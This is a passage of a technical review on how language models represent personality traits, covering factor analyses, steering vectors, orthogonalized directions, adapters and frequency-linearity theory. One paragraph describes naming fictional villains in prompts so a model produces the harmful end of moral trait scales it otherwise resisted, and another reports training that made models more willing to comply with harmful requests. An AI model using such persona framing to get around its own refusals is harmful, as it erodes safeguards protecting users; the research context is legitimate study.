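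In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) measured probabilities instead of internal values. They showed Llama and Mixtral models 208 personal stories and asked for one adjective to describe each author. For each of 100 adjectives, they recorded the log probability that the model would give it. They then applied singular value decomposition to the resulting table, which on data like these amounts to principal component analysis. Five components explained 74.3% of the variance, and the researchers matched them one to one with the Big Five.

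This looks like a better recovery than Cutler and Condon's, but the stories were designed to vary along the same five dimensions that the analysis recovered. GPT-4 wrote them under instructions to write as characters with assigned Big Five traits, producing ten stories for each of the 32 combinations of high and low traits, before filtering. The result is good evidence that a model can detect these traits in a story that doesn't name them, but much weaker evidence that the model would organise traits into five factors without that design. Even with it, the match was imperfect, and "careless" had the highest loading on the component for Extraversion.

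Suh and colleagues also had to correct for word frequency. The average log-probability was −5.7 for "introverted" and −20.0 for "unenvious", which makes "unenvious" more than a million times less likely. They subtracted each adjective's average before looking for components, because differences in word frequency would otherwise have distorted the result. This makes sense for finding personality factors, but it removes most of the information about prevalence.

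### 385 trait scales in Qwen

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, analysing the same kind of trait directions that researchers use for steering. Their human data come from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. The data contain 77 million ratings, from which they kept 2,000 characters and 414 scales. Two scales are related if characters who score high on one tend to score high, or low, on the other.

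They adapted the persona-vector recipe to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each end of a scale, the model responded to ten everyday scenarios while playing five characters whom people had rated as extreme, with three answers each. After the usual filtering by a judge model, 385 scales had enough good answers to yield a direction from one end of the scale to the other.

The prompts named a character as well as a trait, as in Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". When Geng and colleagues named only the trait, the model produced too few usable answers for the harmful end of 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales. Adding a character solved the problem for all 18. Zeng and colleagues had a more severe version of this problem with gpt-oss-20b and the word "evil". Adding a character takes fewer resources than using a fine-tuned model to get around it.

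Geng and colleagues then compared two tables of relations among the 385 scales, one from people and one from the model. Over all 73,920 pairs of scales, the tables correlated at 0.765. None of 10,000 random shuffles of the model's scales produced a correlation close to that. Part of the agreement is easy to achieve, because any system that treats near-synonyms alike will get those pairs right. The researchers therefore grouped the scales that people treat as nearly interchangeable and dropped every pair within a group, about a fifth of all pairs. The correlation fell only to 0.708.

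The character names are a bigger concern than synonyms. Geng and colleagues chose the characters by their human ratings, so two scales that people consider related will often share characters. The model's directions for those scales may then be similar partly because the model was playing the same characters. In a control experiment on 220 scales for which every style of prompt worked, the correlation was 0.775 when prompts used both characters and traits, and 0.635 when they used traits alone. The lower figure is probably a fairer estimate, although it may be slightly too low if the model shows traits less clearly without a character to play. Either way, the model's map of traits resembles the human one quite closely.

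Two principal components explained 37% and 22% of the variance in the model's 385 directions, and no other component reached 10%. The larger is about intellectual competence and includes the scales knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and vague–precise. The other is about warmth and includes friendly–unfriendly, cruel–kind and forgiving–vengeful. These are close to Rosenberg's axes, and nothing in the method favored them. But the directions also vary in ways these two components don't capture. After Geng and colleagues removed the competence component from every direction, the correlation with the human table was still 0.61, and they needed 21 components to explain 90% of the variance.

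The model's 59% for two components is not directly comparable with the 22.4% for five in Saucier and Goldberg's data. Each of the model's directions is an average over many answers, which removes noise and makes any structure look stronger, while the human ratings include the quirks of individual raters. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that models represent personality much more simply than people do.

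### The scales that match badly

Geng and colleagues also scored each scale by comparing how it related to all the others in people and in the model. The median score was 0.80. Scales with an obvious emotional or moral meaning scored highest, such as empath–psychopath and bitter–sweet, both at 0.92. Coke–Pepsi (0.10), insider–outsider (0.01) and androgynous–gendered (−0.04) were near the bottom.

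Their explanation is that people have no firm view on whether a character is more Coke or more Pepsi. Ratings on such scales stay near the midpoint for most characters, so there is little human signal for the model to match. This is convincing for Coke–Pepsi, but less so for leisurely–hurried (0.15) or aloof–obsessed (−0.02), which describe ordinary behaviour. The model may represent some of these traits poorly. Some scales may also have ends that aren't opposites, since a person can be both aloof and obsessed. A low score could therefore come from the raters, the scale or the model. A study that tested the first link by comparing these scores with word frequencies would first have to separate these causes.

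Geng and colleagues also tested whether the directions pick up traits in text that the model didn't write. They ran quotations from 256 other characters through the model and measured how closely the activations aligned with each trait direction. The profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings over all 385 scales, though the quotations contained almost no explicit trait words. The correlation was negative for a few characters whose way of speaking differs from their personality. Little John, for example, talks bluntly and came out as cold, while people see him as a warm companion. So the directions partly track how people with a trait talk, as one might expect given that they were built from a model's own speech. Geng and colleagues did not steer with the directions, and they studied only one model.

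### Why a clustering study found so little

Bouguettaya and Stuart, who counted trait words on Reddit, reached a much more negative conclusion in the same study. They fed the 2,818 adjectives, without surrounding text, to a model that turns each into a list of 768 numbers. They then sorted the lists into six groups with k-means, which assigns each item to exactly one of a fixed number of groups. The tightest group included "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable". Basic features of the words seemed to drive the sorting, which they took as "only weak support for the lexical hypothesis". When they repeated the sorting with the adjectives as they occur in Reddit comments, they got broad groups such as general description and negative feeling.

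Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from differences in the models' inputs. An adjective on its own provides little information beyond its spelling and typical uses, and adjectives that start with "un-" resemble each other. Cutler and Condon put each adjective in a sentence about a person and used the model's predictions for the neighbouring words. Geng and colleagues used whole answers in which a character acts out the trait, so the spelling of the trait word could hardly matter.

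Clustering is also the wrong tool for finding dimensions. "Kind" and "cruel" are opposite ends of one dimension, but k-means should put them in different groups. If traits spread smoothly along a few dimensions, as people do in height and weight, there are no natural groups to find. Bouguettaya and Stuart acknowledge that personality may not cluster in a way that k-means can detect. They tried other clustering methods with similar results, but these are also designed to find groups. The long list of adjectives, with its many rare and prefixed words, may have worsened the results. It can't be the whole explanation, because Cutler and Condon still recovered the first three components from almost 18,000 words.

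The studies also had different standards of success. Cutler and Condon asked whether a model's relations among traits match human ones, as did Geng and colleagues. Bouguettaya and Stuart mostly asked which set of categories best describes the differences between Reddit communities, and they preferred the Big Five. On their one numerical comparison, a test of fit to 300 questionnaire items, the Big Five scored only slightly higher (0.312) than the two sets of clusters (0.308 and 0.297).

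### The Assistant Axis

The structure also depends on which traits and characters are included. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and 240 traits, from lists they drew up with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. They prompted three open models to answer 240 questions in each role, then averaged the activations for each role over its answers. In a principal component analysis of the roles, four components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

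The largest component was very similar in all three models. Characters like bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. When a model answered without a role to play, its activations fell close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret this component as how much the model is behaving like its default assistant character. They defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activations of the default assistant minus the average over all fully played roles, and found that it points in much the same direction as the component.

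The map of the 240 traits was simpler. It took four components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. The largest component runs from calm, methodical and conscientious to edgy and mercurial in Gemma and Qwen, and from diplomatic and supportive to flippant, petty and bitter in Llama. Both components partly reflect warmth and competence, but they look more like a contrast between what developers want from an assistant and what they don't. Geng and colleagues may have found a more human-like pair of axes because they had their model play fictional characters and used scales devised for rating such characters.

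Lu and colleagues also found this axis before post-training. When they ran the role-playing answers through the pretrained version of Gemma, they got almost the same components, with similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the first three. A fair amount of similarity is expected because both versions of the model were given identical text, but the result still suggests that the model learned to distinguish consultants from bards from its pretraining data.

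### From shared variation to steering

A factor shows that some traits vary together, which in human language seems to have little to do with how often the words for those traits are used. Roivainen reports that the adjectives at the core of a Big Five or HEXACO factor are no more common than adjectives that load moderately on several factors. "Honest" appears in descriptions of people in books about as often as the 100 least-used adjectives from one Big Five study combined. Yet honesty has no factor of its own in the Big Five, where it falls between Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and gets one only when researchers extract six factors.

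A trait's position in a principal component analysis doesn't guarantee that the model represents the trait cleanly. Subtracting the average activation for one set of text from the average for another always gives a direction, whatever the texts are, and that direction will have a position in the analysis. Qwen has a Coke–Pepsi direction in this sense. Averaging also hides any differences among the individual examples.

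Testing whether a direction controls behaviour requires steering experiments. Lu and colleagues steered models along the Assistant Axis. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to take on other identities, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. But they say they interpreted the other components mainly by looking at which roles and traits lie at each end, and that confirming those interpretations would also require steering.

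Some evidence also suggests that the relationships between traits in models' behaviour only loosely match those in people. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompts, examples and training to strengthen 24 traits one at a time, and measured how the others changed. They had Claude Opus 5.5 predict these side effects from what psychologists know about correlations between human traits. For one form of training, the predictions correlated with the observed changes at 0.32, while the changes in different models correlated with each other at about 0.69. Training models to be more cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Hunter and colleagues did not steer models by adding a direction to activations, so steering could follow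 the human pattern more closely.

A rare trait such as corrigibility may well get a usable direction from related common traits. But two components account for 59% of the variance among Qwen's trait directions, so much of the corrigibility direction could consist of general warmth and competence. Steering along it might then make the model friendlier and more careful, but no more willing to accept correction.

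## Whether personality factors can be steered separately

The Big Five summarise much of how people describe one another, so they can be used to test whether factor structure explains how well models can be steered. If it does, steering along one factor's direction should strongly change the matching trait without changing the other four. Most studies find a strong change in the matching trait, but few find that the others stay the same. Complete independence may be an unrealistic standard, because people's scores on Big Five questionnaires correlate, even though varimax rotation makes factors uncorrelated by construction. A model that copied human personality exactly would therefore still show some overlap.

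### How overlapping directions interact

The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the direction for extraversion is $u = (1, 0)$ and the direction for agreeableness is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is

$$u \cdot v = 1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$$

Adding $u$ to a model's activations moves them by 1 along the extraversion direction and by 0.6 along the agreeableness direction. To steer agreeableness without moving extraversion, a researcher can subtract the shared part:

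$$v - 0.6u = (0, 0.8)$$

The remaining agreeableness vector has only 0.8 of its original length. Rescaling it to length 1 doesn't fully make up for the loss, because each unit of steering then moves the activations only 0.8 units along the original agreeableness direction.

This subtraction also treats the traits unequally, since steering with $u$ still moves agreeableness by 0.6. A symmetric method turns both directions away from each other by the same angle until they are perpendicular. In the example, each turns by about 18 degrees and has a cosine of 0.95 with its original direction. Each new direction still overlaps with the other trait's original direction, so adding the new extraversion direction moves the activations by 0.32 along the original agreeableness direction.

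### Questionnaires and open-ended answers

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain each answer. They then gave the model these explanations as descriptions of a character to imitate, asked it ten unrelated questions and recorded its activations. At each layer, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' scores on each trait. This method uses the whole range of scores, while the persona-vector recipe uses only two contrasting groups.

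The five directions had little overlap. They also cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, especially in the middle and late layers, even though the researchers hadn't used these adjectives to find the directions. This is good evidence that the model represents the traits. The low overlap may partly come from the method, because regression gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, which would include a large shared factor. Steering with the directions of greatest variation didn't work reliably, and these were almost perpendicular to the regression directions.

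Frising and Balcells tested steering by asking the model to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten. Half were extraverted, such as "I am the life of the party", and half were introverted. With the best version of the extraversion direction, the model's choices shifted steadily from one kind to the other as the steering coefficient changed. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect. Steering also made little difference to open-ended answers, which the researchers read but did not score.

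Steering may have had a weak effect on Llama 3.3's long answers because the direction was added only at the last token of the prompt. A multiple-choice answer comes right after that token, while a long answer can return to the model's usual style as it continues. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) added directions throughout the answer in 14 models and kept raising the coefficient until the text lost fluency. Steering with a difference of averages then changed open-ended answers more effectively than an established prompting method in 11 of the 14 models, so the weak result in Llama 3.3 is not a general limit on steering the Big Five.

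However, Blas and colleagues found that steering one trait also changed others. In people, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and low Neuroticism tend to go together, as do Extraversion and Openness. The correlations that steering produced did not fit these two groups.

### Finding a direction and writing with it

A direction that detects a trait may be useless for changing it. *The Steerable Self* (2026) compares three interventions in small Llama models, at both the high and the low end of each Big Five trait. Activation addition is the standard method from the persona-vector recipe. Probe steering trains a linear classifier, or probe, to tell high-trait activations from low-trait ones and pushes along the direction the classifier relies on. Directional ablation adds nothing and instead deletes the part of the activations that lies along a direction $\hat v$ of length 1:

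$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Activation addition gave the most consistent results in both directions and raised average judge scores by about 25% at the best layer. Probe steering and ablation did not shift behaviour reliably, although all three methods peaked at the same layers.

A classifier can succeed by using any reliable difference between two sets of activations, even one that has little influence on what the model writes. For example, Blas and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from "Yes" and "No" answers to questions about whether a statement described the model. The classifiers had perfect accuracy for every trait, layer and model, which the researchers attribute to the meanings of "yes" and "no". Ablation has a different weakness. It can only remove what is already there, so it has little to delete in a model that shows no anxiety.

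Even with activation addition, the two ends of one factor can respond very differently. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the persona-vector recipe to extract a separate direction for each end of the Big Five in Qwen2.5-7B. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 without steering and at a coefficient of 2:

| Factor | High end | Unsteered → steered | Low end | Unsteered → steered |
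|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | inventive | 63.3 → 96.1 | consistent | 51.1 → 79.5 |
| Conscientiousness | dependable | 93.5 → 92.7 | careless | 2.8 → 96.2 |
| Extraversion | outgoing | 45.4 → 97.7 | solitary | 30.5 → 62.4 |
| Agreeableness | compassionate | 90.8 → 97.1 | self-interested | 7.7 → 20.8 |
| Neuroticism | nervous | 13.0 → 96.8 | calm | 96.1 → 95.5 |

The changes for dependable, compassionate and calm are small because these traits had little room to increase. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar ceiling for Openness in base models and suggests that pretraining already favours abstract, exploratory language. If so, Openness is harder to increase because it is prevalent in text.

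Self-interest had 92 points left to gain and gained 13, so a lack of headroom can't explain the small increase. Feng and colleagues attribute it to safety training, which is plausible, but developers presumably don't want careless assistants either, and carelessness rose by 93 points. Conscientiousness and Agreeableness are both well-established factors in human data, so being well established doesn't predict how well either end of a factor will steer.

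### Forcing the directions apart

The most direct test of whether traits can be steered independently is to remove the overlap between their directions and see whether steering one still changes the others. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) did this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* with Big Five directions in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered each trait up and down, had a judge model rate all five traits from 1 to 5 in both cases, and took the difference between each trait's two ratings, which can be at most 4.

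With the original directions, steering Llama changed the target trait by 3.1 points on average. The largest change in a non-target trait also averaged 3.1 points. Steering toward Openness, for example, raised Openness by 3.1 points and lowered Neuroticism by 3.5.

After the symmetric method made all five directions perpendicular, the target effect averaged 3.1 and the largest side effect averaged 2.9. In Ministral, the target effect fell from 2.4 to 2.3 and the largest side effect from 2.6 to 2.2. Removing the overlap can weaken steering, according to the paper's abstract, but here it barely did, and it reduced the side effects only slightly.

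The geometry accounts for part of this. In Llama, the new directions kept 83% to 94% of the original signal, so each probably still pointed partly along the other traits' original directions. Later layers may also turn separate changes in the activations into similar wording. The traits overlap in the text itself, since an enthusiastic answer about trying new things will probably strike a judge as open, sociable and relaxed. Finally, a change of three points out of a possible four is close to the limit of the scale, so gentler steering might have separated the traits better.

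Fluency fell more than steering strength did. For Extraversion, it dropped from 4.9 to 3.8 when Bhandari and colleagues steered upward and from 4.3 to 3.6 when they steered downward. But the 4.9 and 4.3 come from an earlier study by the same group, and for Openness, methods that removed only some of the overlap between directions reduced fluency about as much as the symmetric method did. So it isn't clear that making the directions perpendicular caused the drop.

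When Bhandari and colleagues subtracted the overlaps between traits one trait at a time, steering Llama toward Conscientiousness or Extraversion lowered the trait by about three points instead of raising it. They attribute this to the order of the subtractions. A simpler explanation is that standard software for this calculation can reverse a direction's sign, and their diagnostics show at least one direction that was exactly reversed.

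Some failures had little to do with overlap. Steering Neuroticism changed it by 3.1 points in Llama but by 0.7 in Ministral, where the change fell to about zero once the directions were perpendicular. Bhandari and colleagues suspect the models responded differently because their developers trained them differently.

Feng and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about steering traits independently. They held the coefficient for "outgoing" at 1 and varied the coefficient for "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Each unit changed Agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points out of 100 and Extraversion by only 0.6. But this result covers only one pair of traits, and both scores were already high, at 91 and 85, so neither had much room to rise. In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, steering Agreeableness moved Extraversion by 2.4 points out of 4 in Llama, even when the steering directions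 were perpendicular.

Steering several traits at once makes interference between them easier to see. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. Their separately trained probes overlapped, notably for Extraversion and Openness. Using these probes together moved the three traits by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale and raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, from 10 to 27.

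They then trained the probes in sequence, mixing ordinary activations with activations that the earlier probes had shifted, so that each new probe had to rely on a signal that still worked when the other traits changed. The overlap shrank, the three traits moved by 0.7 to 1.4 points, and perplexity rose only to 15. Probe steering can therefore work, although it failed in *The Steerable Self*. The method seems to help with combining traits, but the reported scores cover only the three target traits, so we can't tell how much the other two moved. Zeng and colleagues also found that the result of steering two traits together depends on whether the model already shows each one by default.

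### Changing the weights instead

*Persona Cartography* (2026) uses training to separate the traits. The researchers trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights, to amplify or suppress each Big Five trait in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. An adapter can be scaled like a steering direction, and several can be added together. If $\Delta W_E$ and $\Delta W_C$ are the weight changes for Extraversion and Conscientiousness, a combined model has the weights

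$$W' = W + a\,\Delta W_E + b\,\Delta W_C$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each trait. Target traits mostly moved steadily with these numbers, and the effects of combined adapters were approximately additive. Each adapter changed its own trait most but affected others too.

Adapters have an advantage here because their training instructions required changing one trait while holding the other four constant, whereas a difference of averages includes no such requirement. But some of the behavioural change came from the training procedure itself. A control adapter trained to leave all five traits unchanged increased unwarranted apologies by Llama 3.1 8B almost as much as the adapter for higher Agreeableness.

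*Personality in weight space*, an unpublished follow-up with 134 adapters for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, finds less independence. Adding the factor direction for warmth to the model's weights changed Agreeableness about ten times as much as it changed the other traits on average, but adding the one for fearful withdrawal changed all five traits by similar amounts. The effect of combining directions differed from the sum of their separate effects by about half that sum, and the error was largest when the directions had opposing effects. The adapted models' questionnaire answers correlated with a judge's ratings of their behaviour at 0.40 for Extraversion and −0.15 for Agreeableness, which is a reason to be cautious about steering results that rest on questionnaires.

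The Big Five may be the wrong factors for a language model. To look for traits that nobody had named in advance, *Persona Cartography* collected 2,500 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and had the model answer 72 forced-choice questions after each one. Factor analysis of the answers gave four factors, labelled tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution, which partly replicated in other models. The paper also trained adapters to amplify and suppress initiative. The suppressing adapter was weaker and less specific than the amplifying one, and both reduced epistemic caution. Factors derived from a model's own behaviour are therefore not necessarily easier to steer separately.

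### Strong directions, poor separation

A direction is easy to find when many traits vary together along it, as they do along the warmth and competence components that Geng and colleagues found in Qwen. Almost any set of contrasting examples will then differ along that direction. This is probably why differences of averages, classifiers and regression can all produce usable Big Five directions in at least some settings.

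The drawback is that traits loading on the same factor are hard to steer separately. If the two directions in the worked example had a cosine of 0.9 instead of 0.6, removing the overlap would leave only 0.44 of the original length, and estimation errors would make up more of the remainder. A trait can therefore get a high steerability score mainly because its factor is easy to steer. If common traits tend to lie closer to the large factors, they could appear more controllable than rare ones even when steering changes little that is specific to them. A comparison of prevalence with steerability thus has to measure side effects as well as the target trait.

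## How frequent text could produce a linear representation

The usual explanation for why common traits would have cleaner directions than rare ones is that a model has limited space, and pretraining fills it with whatever helps most to predict text, which favours things that come up often. Most of the theory concerns features of text in general, and the best measurements are of facts, such as which city is the capital of France, so dispositions may not behave the same way.

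### What a feature is worth

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near 0. A feature is any property of the text that the model could usefully represent, such as the speaker's rudeness.

Suppose that representing a feature lowers the loss by 1 on every token where the feature is relevant and has no effect on other tokens. A feature that is relevant once per thousand tokens then lowers the average loss by 0.001, and one that is relevant once per million lowers it by 0.000001. In two trillion training tokens, the common feature is relevant two billion times and the rare one two million times, so the model has plenty of examples to learn either. But if it has room for only one, representing the common feature lowers the average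 loss a thousand times more.

The rare feature could reduce loss more each time it applies, but probably not a thousand times more, since even a model that guesses evenly among 100,000 possible tokens has a loss of only 11.5 nats per token. Dispositions do have the advantage of staying relevant for a long time. Once a novel establishes that a landlord is cruel, his cruelty helps predict much of what he says for the next 300 pages.

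### Superposition

A model with a thousand numbers per token has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and many more features than that would be useful. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this problem in a tiny network that squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

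Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In one experiment, the network had only two numbers in which to store five features of different importance. When the features were nearly always present, it stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

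Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It causes interference, because a feature that is present also produces a faint false signal for every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. When features are rare, false signals are rare too, and the benefit of the extra storage outweighs the interference.

Most of their experiments gave every feature the same frequency and varied only its importance, but frequency is easy to add. Let feature $i$ be present with probability $p_i$. If only one feature is present at a time, with a value of 1, and if all features are equally important and the offsets are 0, the expected reconstruction error is

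$$L = \sum_i p_i \Bigl[(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \max(0,\, W_i \cdot W_j)^2\Bigr]$$

The first term in the brackets is the error on the feature itself, and the second is the false signals it causes in other features.

Now take a common feature with $p = 1/1{,}000$ that already has a direction of length 1. A rare feature with $q = 1/1{,}000{,}000$ could also get a direction of length 1, whose cosine with the common one is $c$. Leaving the rare feature out costs $q$. Including it costs $(p+q)c^2$, because each feature now sets off a false signal of size $c$ in the other. Including it therefore pays only if

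$$c^2 < \frac{q}{p+q} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}001}$$

or $c < 0.032$, which is within two degrees of a right angle. If both features were common, any cosine below 0.71 would do. The same is true if both are rare, so rare features can afford to overlap with one another but not with common ones.

In a space of a thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. With that much overlap, the benefit of representing a rare feature in a random direction would roughly equal the harm from interference with one common feature, and would be less than the harm from interference with a few dozen. A real network can reduce this harm, because overlap between opposite directions carries no penalty in the formula and a negative offset can filter out faint false signals.

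Frequency also mattered in later toy models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a similar network received 1,000 features, a few very common and most rare, and tended to represent the more frequent ones. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that networks learn very rare features more slowly because those features appear less often in training.

Elhage and colleagues also found that a model either drops a feature, represents it in dimensions shared with other features or gives it its own dimension, and that it switches abruptly between these options as conditions change. If large models behave similarly, prevalence might have a big effect over a narrow range and almost none elsewhere. But the researchers say it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

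### Searching a real model for rare concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network used to find features in a large model. It learns a dictionary of directions and describes each of the model's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions, and checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own direction.

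Concepts mentioned often in training text almost always had an entry, while rare ones mostly didn't. A concept had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of entries in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million in use, so a concept reached that chance at a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion entries to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

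This threshold may be a limit of the dictionary more than of the model. The researchers trained the dictionaries on text much like Claude's pretraining data, so the same concepts were rare in both. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. A model can also represent a rare concept by combining common ones. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

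### Ratios and counts

Limited space explains why a model might neglect rare features, but not why the features it does represent should be linear. One explanation comes from older models that give each word a single vector. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) treats a word as a set of yes-or-no attributes and assumes that each attribute separately multiplies the chance of two words appearing together. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so word vectors that reproduce the logarithms can also be sums, in which each attribute contributes its own direction.

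Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked out when the same step leads from France to Paris and from Germany to Berlin. If $p(x)$ is the frequency of word $x$ and $p(x,y)$ is how often $x$ and $y$ occur together, the following quantity must be the same for every pair:

$$\log \frac{p(x,y)^2}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

(Two further conditions concern how the pairs relate to each other.) Raw frequency cancels out of this expression. If two words each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and occur together with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the value is log 0.01, or −4.6. If all three frequencies are ten times lower, the value is still −4.6. So in principle, a rare relation can be just as linear as a common one.

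Frequency still matters because rare pairs are noisier. Word vectors reproduce their statistics less accurately, and a small change in a low count has a large effect on the ratio. In Wikipedia, common countries and their capitals occur together a median of 3,436.5 times, and adding and subtracting vectors solved 95.4% of analogies based on these pairs. For countries and their currencies, the median was 19 and the success rate 9.2%. Across the 14 kinds of analogy that Ethayarajh and colleagues list, frequency and success rate have a rank correlation of about 0.7. One exception is cities and their US states, which had the highest median frequency, at 4,483, but a success rate of 74.4%.

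For modern language models, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, proved a similar result. Their model of text has hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as male or female, that determine the next token. A concept is linear, apart from some directions the proof has to set aside, if its odds are the same in every context that leaves it open:

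$$\ln \frac{\hat p(\text{without the concept} \mid \text{context})}{\hat p(\text{with the concept} \mid \text{context})} = \text{constant}$$

This condition also concerns a ratio, so odds of one in a million would satisfy it as well as even odds. But most dispositions probably don't satisfy it. For example, the odds of a rude remark are much higher in a comment thread than in a letter of condolence, even if nothing in either text so far indicates what its author is like.

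Jiang and colleagues also found that models can come to represent concepts linearly without matched odds. Part of a model's task is to distinguish contexts that require a concept from contexts that rule it out. In a simplified version of that task, gradient descent (the standard training method) makes the concept's difference vectors point the same way. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between a concept's difference vectors was at least 0.97. But each concept had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, given the concepts it depended on, so the simulations provide little evidence about rare concepts.

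*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that arguments based on how a model turns activations into probabilities formally cover only the last layer. Researchers usually steer at a middle layer, so these arguments don't formally cover most steering.

### Linear maps for facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements of frequency and linearity in large models, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They used three open models with public pretraining data (OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J) and 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's largest city, a company's chief executive and a person's mother. Each fact links a subject (France) to an object (Paris). They excluded one relation, the continent on which a landmark stands, because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

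For each relation, they looked for one linear map from the activations at the subject, $s$, to the activations from which the model predicts the object, $o$:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

To find $W$, they took eight examples, calculated how small changes in $s$ would change $o$, and averaged the results. The same $W$ and $b$ then have to work for the whole relation, taking France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo.

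Their main measure of success is a causality score. Suppose the model correctly completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The researchers run the map backwards to find the change in $s$ that should turn the answer into "guitar":

$$s \leftarrow s + W^{+}(o_{\text{guitar}} - o_{\text{trumpet}})$$

Here $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. They check whether the model now prefers "guitar", and the causality score is the share of such edits that work. Such an edit resembles steering, but the added vector depends on the two objects being swapped, while a trait direction is the same for every input.

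Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens of the OLMo models' training data for roughly 10,000 terms and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. The correlations were lower for how often the subject appeared at all (0.66) and how often the object did (0.59), so seeing the two together seems to matter most.

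Above a certain average number of co-occurrences, relations had causality scores above 0.9, which the researchers consider nearly perfectly linear. This threshold was about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. An earlier abstract, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, gives 4,400 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, though three models are too few to tell. The thresholds held throughout training, so a relation that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens was very likely to be linear already. Some relations below the threshold were also linear.

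Naming a star's constellation is an exception. OLMo-7B got 84% of these questions right after seeing a few examples, but the causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. So a model can answer questions correctly without representing the relation in this linear form. OLMo-7B may have done well partly because some stars in the dataset have names like "rho01 Cnc", in which "Cnc" is short for Cancer, so it could sometimes work out the answer from the name.

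### Does frequency cause the linearity?

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require pretraining models again on altered data. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) speculates that linear relations may be easier to learn from few examples. That doesn't explain why linear relations would appear more often in the corpus, but it would mean that some kinds of relation need much less text than others.

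The pattern is also weaker for individual facts than for whole relations. When Merullo and colleagues used linearity to predict frequency, their estimates of how often an object occurred were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their estimates of how often a subject and object occurred together were barely better than guessing the average.

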